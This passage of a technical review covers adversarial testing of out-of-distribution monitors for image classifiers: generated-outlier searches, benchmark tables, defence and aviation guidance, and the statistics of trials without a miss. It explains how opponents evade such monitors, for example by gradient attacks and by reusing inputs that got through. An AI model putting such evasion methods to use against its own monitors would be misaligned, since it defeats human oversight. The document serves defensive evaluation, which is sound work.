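| CSI | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% | 6,866 |
| ROWL | 99.7% | 87.5% | 67.5% | 96.9% | 65.9% | 260 |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 56.6% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% | 1,774 |
| ATOM | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 61.6% | 1,522 |
| SNGP | 99.4% | 9.6% | 76.1% | 89.2% | 48.8% | 0 |
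| Mahalanobis | 99.3% | 58.1% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% | 2 |
| SSD | 98.9% | 19.9% | 63.1% | 93.6% | 47.9% | 691 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 94.3% | 71.4% | 56.5% | 66.4% | 51.5% | 1,609 |

The first seven detectors score within one point of each other on unaltered house numbers, but their scores span more than 70 points under the StyleGAN2 search. CSI, which learns its features without class labels, does best. Even so, a threshold low enough to flag every house number in its MinRank test would also flag 31% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 82% for outlier exposure.

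The StyleGAN2 search changes the detectors' scores more than their order. Across all 11 detectors, the rank correlation between the unaltered results and those of the search is about 0.8 for house numbers and 0.9 for faces. For the pixel attack on house numbers, it is about −0.3. In this small sample, the ordinary benchmark predicted fairly well which detectors would do better against generated outliers, but not how well they would do, and it predicted neither for the pixel attack.

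GOOD₈₀ is certified against pixel changes, but tilting, shifting and resizing the house numbers brought it close to chance. CSI resists these changes well, probably because it was trained on similar ones. Its lead also depends on which outliers are used. On faces, the StyleGAN2 search cut CSI's AUROC from 89.0% to 48.4%, while ATOM still scored 77.1%.

Engineers can also use the images the search finds to identify what to fix. The Mahalanobis detector confidently accepted pink and cyan images, and the colour search lowered its AUROC on faces to 6.4%. SSD, which also learns without labels, consistently accepted photographs of blonde white women.

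The EvG searches may also have missed much worse cases. The pixel attack barely affected ATOM on house numbers, but Meinke and colleagues' gradient attack cut its AUROC to 8.6% within the same budget.

### Carrying results over, and what a search costs

Yoon and colleagues also tested each detector on the outliers found by searching against the others. Detectors with similar designs tended to accept the same images. Outlier exposure and CSI, which work very differently, each rejected the other's worst cases. A fixed set of these images would make a poor benchmark because it would be hardest for the detector the search targeted and for detectors similar to it.

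Each new detector needs its own search, so Zhang and colleagues' objection to testing detectors on different images applies here too. EvG keeps the search space and the number of steps the same, but the comparison is fair only if the search works equally well against every detector. The pixel attack on ATOM shows that this assumption can fail badly.

A test with 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps each has to score 10 million images. At the speeds Yoon and colleagues measured on one graphics processor, that takes about 30 minutes for outlier exposure and 74 hours for CSI, not counting the time to generate the images. Outlier exposure scores the whole SVHN test set in about five seconds. Training the two StyleGAN2 generators took another 24 hours on two processors. Yoon and colleagues left out one detector, likelihood regret, because it could score only one image at a time.

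### Generated images that target no detector

In 2023, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed generating the test images from the training set alone. They define four kinds of image by comparison with the training data:

| | Same kind of content | Different content |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks similar** | In-distribution | Near-OOD |
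| **Looks different** | Shifted | Far-OOD |

They measure difference in appearance with LPIPS, which compares the features that a fixed network computes for two images. For content, they use the disagreement among several classifiers. If pₜ is the output of classifier t, p̄ the average output of all N classifiers, and H the entropy, then

disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/N) Σₜ H(pₜ)

If one classifier gives an image a 100% probability of being a cat and another gives it a 100% probability of being a dog, their average prediction is 50–50 and their disagreement is 0.69. If both predict 50–50, their disagreement is zero because their predictions are identical.

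The near-OOD generator learns to make realistic images with a low LPIPS distance from the training data and high disagreement. Mukhoti and colleagues then keep only images whose disagreement falls within a set range, 0.4 to 0.8 for ImageNet. To make shifted images, they train a second network to change the appearance of training images substantially while keeping disagreement low.

They tested five or six detection scores on each of six ImageNet networks. The table gives some of the AUROCs. Species is a collection of real photographs of living things.

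| Network and score | ImageNet-O | OpenImage-O | Species | Generated near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16, softmax confidence | 90.7% | 93.3% | 64.1% | 82.6% |
| ViT-L/16, energy | 93.5% | 95.1% | 70.4% | 85.3% |
| ViT-L/16, five-network ensemble | 95.8% | 98.6% | 77.3% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-50, softmax confidence | 52.8% | 58.2% | 51.3% | 53.4% |
| ResNet-50, energy | 57.6% | 63.2% | 55.3% | 56.8% |
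| ResNet-50, five-network ensemble | 62.5% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 60.1% |

Mukhoti and colleagues write that every score is lower on their generated images than on the usual sets, except for Species. Their table has five other exceptions, all for convolutional networks on ImageNet-O. Species was harder than the generated images in all 32 combinations of network and score. The ResNet-50 figures are also oddly low compared with the average of 84.6% that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured for softmax confidence on OpenImage-O across 13 convolutional networks.

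On all six networks, the scores ranked in the same order on the generated images as on ImageNet-O. Mukhoti and colleagues take this agreement as support for their method, which lets engineers compare detectors when they have no suitable OOD data. They acknowledge that the agreement supports the method only if the usual benchmarks predict performance in use. Most of the scores they compared are also closely related, because they are computed from the same classifier outputs.

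Rankings are less stable in a wider comparison. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) tested zero-shot detectors, which need no training on the known classes, in 17 domains. The Mahalanobis score performed best on average but failed badly on ImageNet. NegLabel's worst result was better than any other detector's worst, though it still did poorly on CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

In one respect, Mukhoti and colleagues search in the opposite direction from EvG, because their near-OOD generator learns to increase disagreement among networks, which is a common OOD score. If all the networks confidently mistook an unfamiliar object for a dog, their disagreement would be close to zero and the filter would discard the image, even though an attacker would look for such images.

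The shifted images were used to measure calibration error, the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, not to test OOD detection. For ViT-L/16, calibration error was 22.8% on the shifted images and 12.7% on ImageNet-A. Part of the error on the shifted images may come from the generator, because the networks also have low disagreement when they agree on a label other than the original one.

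### Who confirms that an image is an outlier

Mukhoti and colleagues checked their labels with a second group of classifiers, which mostly failed to assign the near-OOD images to the CIFAR-10 classes they came from. The researchers take this as evidence that the content had changed. But classifiers also fail on most of ImageNet-A, whose objects do belong to known classes. The generated images contain patches of known objects in an odd order, and Mukhoti and colleagues argue that a test image need not show any real object. That may be reasonable for comparing detectors, but results on such images are weak evidence about which real objects a detector would wrongly accept.

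Mistaken labels affect a search more than a fixed set. If 1% of the labels in a fixed set were wrong, a perfect detector would lose only half a point of AUROC. A search selects the images that look most familiar, so it may return mostly mislabelled ones.

Yoon and colleagues probably avoided this problem because house numbers and faces are so unlike CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. It would be serious for near-OOD images. For example, CIFAR-100 includes wolves, and a generator trained on them might produce images that most people would call dogs, which are a CIFAR-10 class. A person could check the final images by hand, which would take less than three hours for 5,000 images at two seconds each.

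The ID and OOD labels of real photographs also need checking. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) collects 655 ImageNet validation images that human experts and AI models judged to show none of the dataset's 1,000 classes. These are hard outliers because people approved them when ImageNet was built. They also make up 1.3% of the 50,000 images that the main benchmarks draw on for their ID data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* found the opposite mistake, a copy of an ImageNet validation image in a set labelled far-OOD.

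### The generator's limits

EvG can find only outliers that its generator can produce. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that a detector with a perfect EvG result might still miss other kinds. Their StyleGAN2 networks sometimes produced noise during a search, though not when sampled normally. Yoon and colleagues kept these images because noise is also out-of-distribution. Some of the poor detector results in the StyleGAN2 column may therefore come from noise, which a camera would be unlikely to produce.

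Generated images can also make a test too easy. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used SDXL-Turbo, a fast diffusion model, to make 5,000 images at each of many levels of difference from ImageNet. They combined class names from ImageNet-21K with 51 visual styles, from photographs to paper cut-outs. They tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50.

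The AUROC of the softmax baseline rose by 5.59 points for each step up in semantic shift on real photographs, but by only 2.33 on generated images. For nearest neighbours, the rise was 6.64 points on real photographs and 3.30 on generated images. The rises were smaller on generated images because most detectors did better on those whose content was close to ImageNet's. Long and colleagues suspect that the detectors were picking up patterns typical of generated images, in which case part of their success did not come from detecting new classes.

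CLIP measures how far each image is from ImageNet. For the generated set, Long and colleagues applied it to the text prompts rather than the finished images, so an image would end up at the wrong level if the diffusion model ignored part of its prompt.

Diffusion models also do better on some subjects than on others. *RODEO* suggests that certain generators produced poor outliers because their training data consisted mostly of natural images and portraits. *BOOD* (2025) warns of a similar problem with datasets that differ greatly from a diffusion model's training data. A search on factory parts or medical scans might therefore explore only a small, unrealistic part of the space.

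### Diffusion models since 2025

Much recent work uses diffusion models to train detectors. *GOOD* (2025), unrelated to the certified detector of the same name, generates images by following the gradient of the energy score towards less familiar ones. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains on generated outliers close to the known classes. With ImageNet as the known data, it reports an AUROC 2.80 points higher and an FPR@95 11.13 points lower than earlier methods. *Bad-OOD* reports that such outliers often fall either so close to the known data that they may overlap with it or so far away that they look unrealistic.

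A tester could reverse GOOD's guidance by asking for an unknown class and steering towards images that the detector accepts. This would pursue EvG's aim with a much broader generator, but keeping the labels correct would be harder, because lowering the outlier score could also turn the object into one from a known class.

Most recent tests with generated images are fixed sets or target classifiers:

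- *ClimaOoD* (2025) has more than 10,000 generated images of unusual objects in six driving scenarios under varied weather. It also serves as training data.
- BROAD mixes images from Stable Diffusion and an older generator with standard attacks. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses it to compare post-hoc detectors.
- *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards natural-looking images that a classifier gets wrong. Many of these images also fool other classifiers.

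Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, checked whether results on generated images predict results on real ones. They altered chest X-rays and mammograms to show, for example, how the same patient might look on a different scanner, and tested three kinds of classifier. Results on the generated images predicted performance on real shifted data much better than results on images with simple brightness or contrast changes did, and gave a ranking of the models closer to the real one. An equivalent check for EvG would be to photograph real house numbers like the ones its search found and test whether the detector accepts them too.

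## What an assurance claim requires of the test

Before approving a system, an official or a buyer needs test results that support an assurance claim, which states a property of the system and the conditions under which it holds. One such claim is that fewer than 1% of the objects in front of the camera get a wrong label that the monitor accepts, even when a customer is trying to fool it. A test result such as "the monitor has an AUROC of 95% on near-OOD images" can't support this claim if the images were chosen without regard to that customer. Official rules vary in how clearly they require testers to consider such an opponent.

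### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

US policy on autonomous weapons has mentioned adversaries since 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, January 2023) applies to weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy, but not to unarmed vehicles. It requires enough testing to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

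The Department of Defense's 2012 version was stricter. It required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked against adaptive adversaries, and it did not limit those adversaries to practicable countermeasures. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, calls the newer wording a softer requirement. Testers can at least meet it, since no finite number of trials can ensure anything, though the directive's section on testing still uses "ensure". The added words about countermeasures may matter more. They let officials leave out attacks that no real enemy could carry out, but officials have to decide which attacks those are.

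Four other provisions bear on a monitor:

- Developers must make AI components resilient against "adversarial attacks and spoofing", and testers must confirm that the AI is "robust according to design requirements".
- If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within its limits, it must stop or ask its operator.
- Before fielding, senior officials must check that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data inputs and the way people use the weapon.
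- If the expected countermeasures change substantially, an autonomous weapon that needed senior approval may need it again.

The directive does not mention OOD detectors and sets no metric or threshold. An OOD detector could be part of the required monitoring, but so could a team that reviews recordings every month. The phrase "according to design requirements" also leaves a gap, because a detector whose requirements mention only unfamiliar images could pass that check without being tested against an attack.

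The directive's definition of failure is closer to Guérin and colleagues' view of monitoring than to a novelty benchmark. It covers decoys and spoofing as well as software errors and unexpected situations, so a mistake counts whether or not the input was novel. Under this definition, minimising failures also does not mean never engaging a target, so a monitor that flagged everything would not meet the standard.

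The directive may have changed recently. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the latest update. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

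The memorandum also set a 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing national security AI. It defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions". Testers could satisfy that definition by testing a system in fog and snow, without including adversarial attacks. The memorandum mentions those attacks in its definition of incident response.

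NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* criticises the directive for lacking specific testing protocols for AI. The Department of Defense puts such procedures in lower-level documents. As slides from CSIAC (2025) explain, its instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and its guidebooks explain how. Its manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) covers realistic trials of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Two guidebooks cover testing during development. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February, and the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. The second lists adversarial testing and runtime assurance (checking a system while it operates) among its methods.

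### Guidance from EASA, AMLAS and NIST

Civil guidance is more specific about monitors but often treats attackers separately. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to first define an operational design domain, the range of altitudes, light levels, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. The system should then monitor its inputs and alert users when an input falls outside the range in which the model's performance is guaranteed. EASA deals with attackers under information security, where it expects applicants to identify threats specific to machine learning.

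Monitoring the design domain differs from detecting OOD images because altitude and visibility can come from other instruments, which an attacker who alters only the picture does not affect. But the altered picture can also lie well inside the permitted domain, for example a clear daytime view of a runway with a few changed markings.

AMLAS, a method that University of York researchers published in 2021, helps developers build a safety case, a structured argument that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its role. Developers turn the hazards of the whole system into requirements for the model's performance and robustness. They then verify the model on data that the people who trained it have not used. Once the system is in use, they check that their assumptions about its operating conditions still hold. None of the method's six stages is specifically about attackers, so a tester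 would consider attacks only if the safety requirements covered them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the latest edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in 2025. It classifies attackers by what they want, what they know and what they can control. For example, a "white-box" attacker knows the whole model, while a "black-box" attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Testers can use these categories to describe an attacker, but the taxonomy doesn't define what counts as passing a test.

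| Guidance | What it expects of a monitor | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Notice changes in environment, data inputs and use | Adaptive adversaries, in the main policy |
| EASA | Warn when inputs leave the range the model can handle | Under separate information-security objectives |
| AMLAS | Check that assumptions about operating conditions hold | Only if the safety requirements include one |
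| NIST taxonomy | No requirement | Described by goals, knowledge and control |

None of the four sets a maximum rate of undetected errors under attack. A developer could follow EASA's guidance on input monitoring by using a detector that does well on OpenOOD, and leave attacks to a security team that never looks at the detector's score.

### DARPA's red team

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is building a red team (a group that plays the opponent) for military AI in a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA says researchers have usually tested attacks in simulation or in physical settings with far more control than a battlefield allows, so the risks to systems already in use are "largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, says in a DARPA announcement that there is no well-developed way to assess such systems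 for vulnerabilities.

Varying how much the attacker knows about the system would improve any test of an OOD monitor. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the programme's red team will get different amounts of information about the systems it tests, to show how much access matters. It can matter a great deal for detectors, as it did when Inkawhich and colleagues made images on one CLIP model and tried them on another, so a report that covered only one level of access would mislead its readers.

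### Three thousand trials without a miss

Suppose testers draw 3,000 dangerous inputs at random and the monitor catches them all. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is 0.0998%. The testers can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 0.1%. (A handy approximation for n trials without a miss is 3/n.)

Now suppose that the miss rate is exactly 0.1% and an opponent makes 3,000 independent tries. The probability that at least one gets through is

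1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 95%

The two results are compatible because the tester's result limits how often misses happen, while the opponent may need only one. To keep the opponent's chance of success in 3,000 random tries below 5%, the miss rate would have to be under about 0.0017%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 175,000 random trials without a miss.

Even that would cover only an opponent who tries inputs at random. The tester's calculation assumes that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs, and an opponent who can choose breaks this assumption. Let m(x) be 1 if the monitor misses input x and 0 if it catches it. Testers estimate the average of m(x) over a distribution D, but the opponent cares about the worst case over A, the set of inputs within reach:

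- tester: p = average of m(x) for x drawn from D
- opponent: max m(x) for x in A

If a single input in A gets past the monitor, the second quantity is 1, however small p is.

The assumption of independence also fails, because an opponent can learn from each try, most simply by reusing whatever worked. The table shows the expected number of misses in 3,000 tries if the random miss rate is 0.1% and the monitor always gives the same answer to the same input.

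| Opponent's method | Expected misses |
|---|---|
| Try a new random input every time | 3 |
| Try random inputs until one gets through, then reuse it | About 2,050 |
| Find one in advance on a copy of the system, then reuse it | 3,000 |

Following the score downhill, as in most of the attacks so far, usually finds a miss much faster than random tries do.

Testers can still use statistics when they attack the monitor themselves. If they draw 3,000 starting inputs at random, attack each one and never succeed, they can claim with 95% confidence that this attack succeeds on fewer than 0.1% of inputs from that source. The confidence level accounts for chance in which inputs were drawn. No similar calculation accounts for the quality of the attack, and a better one might succeed on every input. Certificates remove the uncertainty about attack quality, but only for the changes they cover.

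The trials must also be independent. Three thousand video frames of 30 objects may contain little more information than 30 trials, because a monitor that misses an object in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

### Results over a range of budgets

A test at a single perturbation budget can't show how fast protection fails beyond that budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that testers should report a curve instead, as good-practice guidelines have long recommended. Their method uses minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that makes a classifier's label wrong. If d(x) is the smallest change found for image x, then

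ρ(ε) = the share of images with d(x) > ε

is the classifier's measured robust accuracy at budget ε. One run of the attacks gives the whole curve.

The choice of budget strongly affects rankings. Scionis and colleagues compared defended classifiers at the budgets used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and at other budgets. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places under a limit on the ℓ₂ size of the change. On ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places under a limit on the change to each pixel value. The kind of limit also matters, because a defence that withstands faint changes to every pixel may fail against large changes to a few.

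No single attack is best on every image, so Scionis and colleagues combine several and keep the smallest change that any of them finds. They call the result for their whole collection of attacks the attack frontier. Here is how this works for five images, with changes in steps of 1/255:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
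| Attack B | 5 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

At a budget of 4/255, each attack succeeds on two of the five images. A tester who averaged the two attacks' success rates, as TriScore's fixed test does, would report 40%. An opponent who could run both attacks would succeed on four images, or 80%.

Running every attack at full length takes a lot of computing time, so Scionis and colleagues build smaller ensembles step by step, giving more time at each step to whichever attack brings the ensemble closest to the frontier per extra query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They tested the ensembles on 13 defences that they had not used to build them. Under ℓ₂ limits, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 defences with 4,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under ℓ₁ limits, which apply to the sum of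 all the changes, they matched or beat it on eight defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000.

The frontier shows only the best result from the attacks in the collection. If a defence hides its useful gradients from all of them, an attack can be on the frontier and still be far from the true worst case. Scionis and colleagues also attack labels rather than OOD scores. A version for monitors would count an attack as successful only if the label is wrong and the monitor accepts the image. The share of images with d(x) ≤ ε would then be a lower bound on the true rate of undetected errors at budget ε.

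### A protocol from published parts

Separate proposals already contain the parts of a better test. The table combines these parts, and its last column marks what is inferred rather than taken from the sources named beside it.

| Element | Requirement | Source | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Rate of wrong and accepted predictions at one fixed threshold, with a limit on false alarms | Guérin and colleagues; Gursoy and Mansard | A second limit for false alarms on altered inputs |
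| Opponent | Written description of knowledge, access, perturbation budget and physical limits | *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*; *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*; NIST | Number of tries the opponent gets |
| Strata | Near-OOD results separate from far-OOD, and errors on ID inputs included | Zhang and colleagues; Guérin and colleagues | A separate pass mark for near-OOD and for ID inputs |
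| Attacks | Attacks adapted to the detector under test | Lorenz and colleagues; Tramèr and colleagues | Searches over realistic scenes for every physical system |
| Results | Curve over budgets, using the most damaging attack on each input | Scionis and colleagues | Undetected errors in place of wrong labels |
| Team | Testers who did not build the system, and data its developers have not used | AMLAS; DARPA | Full details of the monitor for at least one group of testers |
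| Re-testing | New tests after changes to the system or to expected countermeasures | Department of Defense | Fresh inputs every time, and a count of all attempts |

Testers should fix the threshold, the opponent and the pass marks before they see any results. If they use the test inputs to choose the threshold, the sampling calculation no longer holds. If they choose the opponent's budget after seeing the results, they can always find one small enough for the monitor to pass.

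Each kind of input needs its own pass mark because an opponent can send only the kind that the monitor misses most often, and a pooled average would hide the miss rate for that kind.

Re-testing needs limits too. A monitor whose true miss rate is 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random trials without a miss. If a developer submits 14 versions with that miss rate and tests each on a fresh random sample, there is a 51% chance that at least one passes. Re-using the sample is worse, because the developer can fix the particular inputs that the monitor missed without making it any better on others. A report should therefore give the number of failed attempts as well as the final result.

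An independent team also needs enough qualified people. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's test office, which oversees realistic trials of major weapons, has lost nearly 100 civilian posts. Some of the remaining officers now oversee weapons in areas where they lack expertise. The GAO, the congressional watchdog that made these findings, warns that the office will struggle to oversee testing effectively if the shortage continues.

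The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI is similarly short of staff. As of February 2026, it had filled three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). This matters because Directive 3000.09 takes its definition of "robust AI" from the department's responsible AI strategy. The department's projects also do not always follow its AI guidelines closely, according to another watchdog report in October, covered in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

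### A camera at a scrapyard

A hypothetical scrapyard buys mixed metal by weight. A dishonest supplier wants to be paid for car batteries and sealed gas cylinders too. A camera above a conveyor belt photographs each item, and a classifier assigns it to one of 20 kinds of scrap, including car batteries, which a machine takes off the belt. Gas cylinders are not among the 20 kinds and can explode in the shredder, so a monitor has to stop the belt when one arrives.

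An ordinary benchmark would mix photographs of cylinders, furniture and animals and report an AUROC. The yard's owner needs to know specifically how often a battery reaches the shredder because the classifier mislabels it and the monitor accepts the label, and how often a cylinder gets through.

Before the test, the owner and an outside team write down the following:

- **Threshold:** the monitor may stop the belt for at most 1% of ordinary items.
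- **Opponent:** a supplier who can paint or cover up to 10% of an item's surface but can't touch the camera or the computer. The owner believes that staff at the gate would notice anything more.
- **Knowledge:** the team gets the classifier and the monitor in full, in case a supplier obtains a copy or a similar model.
- **Pass marks:** fewer than 1% of batteries and fewer than 5% of cylinders may get through.

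The team wants to be 95% confident that both pass marks are met, so it allows each a 2.5% chance of error. Even with no misses, that requires at least 368 batteries and 72 cylinders. The team collects 400 batteries and 200 cylinders, so that the cylinders could still pass with a few misses.

The team first searches for damaging patterns on a computer, looking for ones that lower the monitor's score and, for batteries, also change the label. It then paints the best ones on real objects and sends them along the belt. Each object counts as one trial, even if the camera takes 30 photographs of it. Suppose these are the results:

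| Surface altered, up to | Batteries missed, of 400 | Cylinders missed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 8 | 3 |
| 25% | 52 | 30 |
| 50% | 140 | 110 |

The system would have passed on both counts in a test with only unaltered objects. At the agreed limit of 10%, the batteries fail, because 8 misses in 400 is 2%. The cylinders pass, because 3 misses in 200 put the miss rate below about 4.3% at the required confidence. Pooling the two groups would have given 11 misses in 600, or 1.8%, and made the failure on batteries easy to overlook.

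The engineers can also use the split to decide where to start. A better novelty score would do little for the batteries, because a battery is a familiar object. They need to make the label harder to change or find a better way to recognise doubtful labels.

The result for cylinders applies only to the patterns that this team found, and another team might find better ones. It also depends on the staff at the gate noticing cylinders with a quarter of their surface altered, because the miss rate is already 15% at that size. The owner believes they would, but has not tested this, so the gate needs a test too. Finally, the pass mark is a rate per cylinder. At 1.5%, a supplier who sends 50 altered cylinders a year has a 53% chance of getting at least one into the shredder. An owner who can't accept a single explosion needs another safeguard, such as a second sensor that does not rely on appearance.

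### Objections to testing this way

Such tests take far more work than a benchmark. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* states that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the methods and tools are still emerging. Computing time is probably the smaller obstacle. An ensemble of attacks that makes 4,000 queries per image needs 4 million passes through the network to attack 1,000 images, which is manageable for most classifiers. Skilled people are harder to find, and they are needed for every new monitor because, as Tramèr and colleagues concluded, each one requires its own attack.

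Developers can save money by first using ordinary benchmarks and standard attacks, which are cheap, to reject bad monitors, and then having a specialist team test only those that pass. A developer who can't afford the specialist team can still make a narrower claim, for example that the monitor catches unfamiliar objects that nobody has disguised. That claim may be enough for a camera that counts birds in a nature reserve.

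The objection that nobody knows who the opponent will be is harder to answer. The scrapyard's supplier might bribe an employee to move the camera, which tests that only attack the image would miss. Giving the testers full knowledge of the monitor protects against some surprises, since a real opponent will usually know less, but not against kinds of change that nobody thought of. A written description of the opponent at least lets the operator notice when it no longer fits. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a new review after expected countermeasures change.

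Few opponents can change every pixel of an image inside a camera by one brightness level, and a painted pattern also has to survive changes in distance, angle and light. DARPA acknowledges that many attacks have not yet been practically demonstrated in operational settings. A monitor that fails a pixel attack might therefore be adequate at the scrapyard, and one that withstands it might still be inadequate there. The certified detector GOOD₈₀, for example, failed on tilted and resized house numbers. Pixel attacks are useful for finding weaknesses quickly, but a claim about painted cylinders needs final evidence from painted cylinders. If users upload image files directly, a pixel attack is realistic.

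Testers also have to decide whether to keep the test inputs secret. If they publish them, developers can tune their monitors to pass, and opponents get a list of inputs that worked. If they don't, outsiders can't check for mislabelled images or weak attacks, both of which are common in this literature. The White House memorandum allows for secrecy, since it requires the new military test methods to be published only "where appropriate".

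A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, a description of the opponent, the sample sizes and the full curves, and to keep the individual inputs private until the testers retire them. A second team with access to the private inputs could check the labels and repeat the attacks. However, secrecy does not make a fixed test adaptive. Hiding a set of 3,000 photographs stops the developer from tuning the monitor to them, but nobody chose them with this monitor in mind.
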